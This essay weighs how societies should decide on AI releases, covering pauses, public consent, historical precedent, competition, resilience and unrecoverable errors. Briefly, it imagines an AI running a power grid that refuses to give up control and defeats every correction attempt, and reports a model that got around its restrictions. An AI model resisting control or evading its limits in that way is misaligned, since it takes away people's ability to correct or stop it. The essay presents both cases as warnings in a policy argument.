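In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. Since then some developers have become more open to slowing down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that "voluntary slowdowns" would become commonplace until the industry had shared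 safety standards. OpenAI has also promised to press for an international approach to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

If companies agree on a slowdown among themselves, they also decide what it is for and when it ends. The 2025 statement is better in this respect because it makes "strong" public support a condition for ending the ban, though it does not define "strong". A moratorium can be as hard to revise as a release if its supporters never say what would end it.

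Dewey's admirers should also worry that a pause in new models would keep people from learning by trying them. This loss would be limited, because existing models would stay in use. Researchers could, for example, finish a year-long study of an AI tutor before its maker replaced it. People whom a better model might have helped, for example by speeding up the search for a treatment, would lose more, and most of them would never know it.

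| Way of introducing AI | Who frames | Who observes | Who can revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual public release | The developer | Users and bystanders see some effects; the developer holds the combined data | The developer quickly, courts and governments later |
| Secret development, sudden release | The developer | Its staff, until everyone else finds out at once | Only the developer before launch |
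| Restricted release | The developer, sometimes with the government | The selected organisations | The developer, and the government if it has a legal means |
| Approval by a public body | The legislature sets terms and officials apply them | Officials, and the public if they must publish | The body itself, the courts and the legislature |
| Moratorium | Whoever calls it, which in Cambridge was an elected council | Researchers can study existing models but not the use of new ones | Whoever has the power to lift it |

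### Consent and precedent

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technology without the public's consent. A developer can answer that hundreds of millions of people return to ChatGPT every week, and almost none of them are forced to. These people know the product far better than most voters know a party's manifesto, and they can stop using it whenever they like. It would be arrogant for a committee to tell them they have not really chosen it.

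Most users consent to using the product, but some have less choice than others. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. An employee whose performance review depends on using AI is somewhat like Hume's passenger, though with far less to lose by refusing. Users also can't consent on behalf of the teachers and other bystanders whom their choices affect.

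Defenders can also point to historical precedent. McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI's arrival in stages to that of cars, electricity and mobile phones. No public in Dewey's sense framed those technologies in advance, and few people would give them up. Dewey's standard may be flawed if electricity would have failed it.

But the public had considerable influence over how electricity spread. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had it, because private companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. The federal government then lent money to cooperatives, whose members owned the lines and elected the boards, so farmers who had no part in inventing the light bulb could still vote on how their local supply was run. State commissions also controlled what many private utilities could charge. Besides, Dewey wrote his book because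 he thought the public of the 1920s had lost control of the changes around it. The public's failure to control earlier technologies doesn't show that it had no claim to do so, though it does suggest that AI companies will meet the standard imperfectly at best.

### Rivals and legislatures

A company may also say that holding back a model achieves nothing, because someone else will soon release a similar one. In May 2026, four weeks after Glasswing began, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that Mythos was still the strongest on two academic tests of turning flaws into working attacks, but its lead was clearly short. If someone is going to release such a model anyway, it seems better for a careful company to do it first.

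Even a few weeks can be useful, though, as the partners showed by finding thousands of flaws. And if competition leaves a company no real choice, its decision to release is weak evidence of what anyone wants. The natural remedy is a rule that binds all the competitors, and Altman and Pachocki call for coordination partly because commercial and national incentives are hard to escape. One country's law can't bind developers everywhere, but an American law could have covered most of the companies that hurried out chatbots after ChatGPT.

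People in the industry may also overestimate how much is already settled. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, discussed the expectation that machines will take over much of the running of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

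Defenders can add that a release takes no power away from legislators, who can ban a chatbot, tax it or require a licence for it the day after its launch. Several bills before Congress would let officials block a model. If legislators do nothing, that may be because voters are content.

This is right as a matter of law, but legislators can fail to act for other reasons. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills, so a minority can keep a new product free of new rules. If the law already required approval before release, the same minority could protect that requirement from repeal. Congress's inaction therefore reflects the existing law more than what the public wants.

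### Resilience through exposure

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general argument for learning from exposure in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with them when they occur and learning from them. Anticipation works well against familiar dangers. But when people know little about what will go wrong, they are likely to guard against the wrong dangers. They may also block new things that would have made them safer, as vaccines did.

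Adam Thierer applied a similar idea to the internet and other new technologies in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free by default to try new technologies and deal with problems as they arise, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. On this view, a country that kept AI out until it was perfect would be helpless when a bad system arrived from abroad.

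*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more cautiously that controlling what AI can do and who can have it will become harder as training gets cheaper, so societies also need to reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

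They divide the ways of doing this into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, criminals might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that the criminals send fewer emails (avoidance). It could train people to recognise the emails (defence). It could keep some false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful to a rival or a foreign government (remedy).

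Bernardi and colleagues write that adapting to AI usually benefits from deliberate planning and can begin before harm occurs. They recommend staged release to give society more time, testing before release, and outside scrutiny of important decisions. They note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Their argument supports preparing while AI is released slowly, rather than expecting society to adapt simply because AI has been released.

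Frequent exposure may also leave people too busy to prepare. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, describes an urgent effort to repair flaws that AI had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Ball expects each new dangerous ability to set off another such effort before the last one is over. That would leave people little time to consider what they want from AI.

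Officials could check whether society is becoming more resilient. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well a society can cope with shocks from advanced AI. If hospitals took longer to recover from cyberattacks after each new generation of models, for example, that would be a reason to wait longer between releases.

### Errors that people can survive

All these arguments for trial and error assume that people can correct a mistake after making it. The philosopher Robert Goodin questioned this assumption in 1980, when writing about nuclear power. He thought trial and error was suitable only if errors were likely to be small and people could recognise and correct them promptly.

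Suppose a country votes, after a long and fair debate, to let an AI system run its electricity grid. In the first winter, the system makes a mistake and blacks out the country for a day. Some people die, and no later reform can undo those deaths. But engineers restore manual control, an inquiry finds the cause, and voters set stricter terms or end the arrangement in a second vote.

Suppose instead that the system refuses to give up the grid and can defeat every attempt to make it do so. The country framed this trial equally well, and everyone can see the result, but a second vote would achieve nothing. Because such a trial can end democratic control, the public has to decide beforehand whether to run it at all.

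Even a small chance of an unrecoverable error matters if a company takes it repeatedly. Suppose that each of 50 releases carries an independent 1 per cent chance of such an error. The chance of getting through all 50 without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. People could learn from a recoverable error and make later releases safer, but they would not have that opportunity after an unrecoverable one. A clean record is only weak reassurance, because even at this level of risk there would be about a 60 per cent chance of having one.

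Near misses are a partial solution. When OpenAI's long-task model got around its restrictions, the company learned something about more dangerous failures with little harm done. People could keep experimenting with weaker systems in closed conditions and treat small failures as warnings. This works only if large failures resemble small ones, and a system too weak to take control of anything may not show what a stronger one would do.

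Unrecoverable errors can also occur without a machine disobeying. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage could become permanent if nobody curbs it early. Their example is a major disruption to the labour market, which could lead to mass dissatisfaction and an unstable society. That would be much harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

OpenAI has accepted that its doctrine has limits since first setting it out. In 2023 it named three dangers that might come to outweigh the benefits of deployment: helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race. In November 2025 it wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This concession is important because a company cannot safely test whether it can control such a system by deploying it.

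By late 2026 there was some evidence of each of the three dangers. That October, for instance, a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson. Reasonable people can still believe that the benefits are larger. In its 2023 text, OpenAI called for public standards on when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, but it did not specify what evidence would show that the balance of benefits and dangers had shifted, and it left any decision to change its plans to itself.
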